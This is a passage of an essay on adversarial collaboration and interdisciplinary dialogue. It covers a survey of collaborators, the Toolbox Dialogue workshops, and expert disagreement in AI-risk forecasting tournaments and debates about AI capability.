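In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people who had worked on adversarial collaborations. Twenty-nine replied, from 13 projects. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their minds, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. People rarely gave up their original theory, but many thought they now understood when it held and when it didn't.

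Most also thought the work was better than their usual research. But they were judging their own projects, which had taken them a great deal of effort, and no outsider graded the work. Nobody who had started such a project and failed to finish it replied, so the survey's results are probably too favourable. Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the survey, also worked on both forecasting projects.

### Bringing hidden assumptions into the open

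The Toolbox Dialogue Initiative runs workshops for research teams whose members come from different disciplines, with a more modest aim than settling a dispute. It began at the University of Idaho in the 2000s and is now at Michigan State University. Each participant rates how strongly they agree with statements about research, for example that science must test hypotheses, or that researchers can keep their values out of their work. The team then discusses the statements, and the members rate them again.

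This kind of workshop comes closest to putting Hamrick and Mohamed's recommendations into practice. A biologist and an economist may agree that good research needs "evidence" and discover only in discussion that one means experiments and the other statistics. Participants in a similar workshop on deep learning could discuss statements such as "A system that solves unfamiliar problems understands them".

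The ratings are self-reported, and changes in them are hard to interpret. If two people's ratings move apart, their discussion may still have succeeded by revealing a disagreement that the wording had hidden. Testing whether such workshops improve research would require assigning some teams to a workshop and others to an ordinary meeting, then comparing how often each team later had to redo work because of a misunderstanding.

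### From risk and consciousness to capability

Participants in the 2023 debates about AI risk mostly agreed about AI's eventual abilities and disagreed about the consequences, so the debates don't show that experts will ignore evidence about what AI can do. The median concerned participant's estimate of the probability of catastrophe would differ by less than four percentage points depending on whether AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030, and the median sceptic's would stay close to 0.1% either way. By the participants' own estimates, AI's mathematical results of 2026 should therefore leave the argument about risk roughly unchanged.

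Disputes about capability should be easier to resolve, because people can check the answers within months or years. The tournament shows that experts can be badly wrong about such questions. Its published scoring compares forecasts from 2022 with later results, but doesn't show how experts reacted to those results, including whether those who gave the olympiad result a 2% chance then raised their expectations for other tasks.

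Cogitate's methods would work well for arguments about tests. If Apple's researchers and their critics had designed the puzzles together, they could have ruled out the impossible river crossings and agreed on whether a program counts as an answer. But a critic who lost could still say that the puzzles were never central to the claim that models can't reason, just as a neuroscientist can respond to a failed prediction by locating consciousness in another part of the brain.

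The comparison with consciousness is closest for questions such as whether a language model *understands*, where people disagree, as they do in neuroscience, about what they are trying to explain as well as how to explain it. The comparison is much weaker for questions such as whether a model can do a freelancer's work to a professional standard.

### Agreement is a different goal from better argument

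Neither the tournament nor the AI collaboration got experts to agree, but agreement isn't worth much by itself. In 2022, superforecasters and experts agreed that AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, and both groups were wrong. People can also agree because they are tired, polite or impressed by the other side's reputation.

Disagreement can even be useful. The median of the tournament participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by roughly one standard deviation. Taking the median helps partly because people make different mistakes, so it would help less if discussion had led them all to make the same ones.

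The AI collaboration did rather well by the standard of better argument. The two sides could state each other's main points. They found that they disagreed more about how quickly AI would become powerful than about whether it would, and each put numbers on what would change its mind. Next time, organisers could test understanding more strictly by mixing real sceptics' arguments with imitations written by their opponents, then asking other sceptics to pick out the imitations. If those sceptics did no better than chance, the opponents would have shown that they understood the arguments, whether or not they accepted them.
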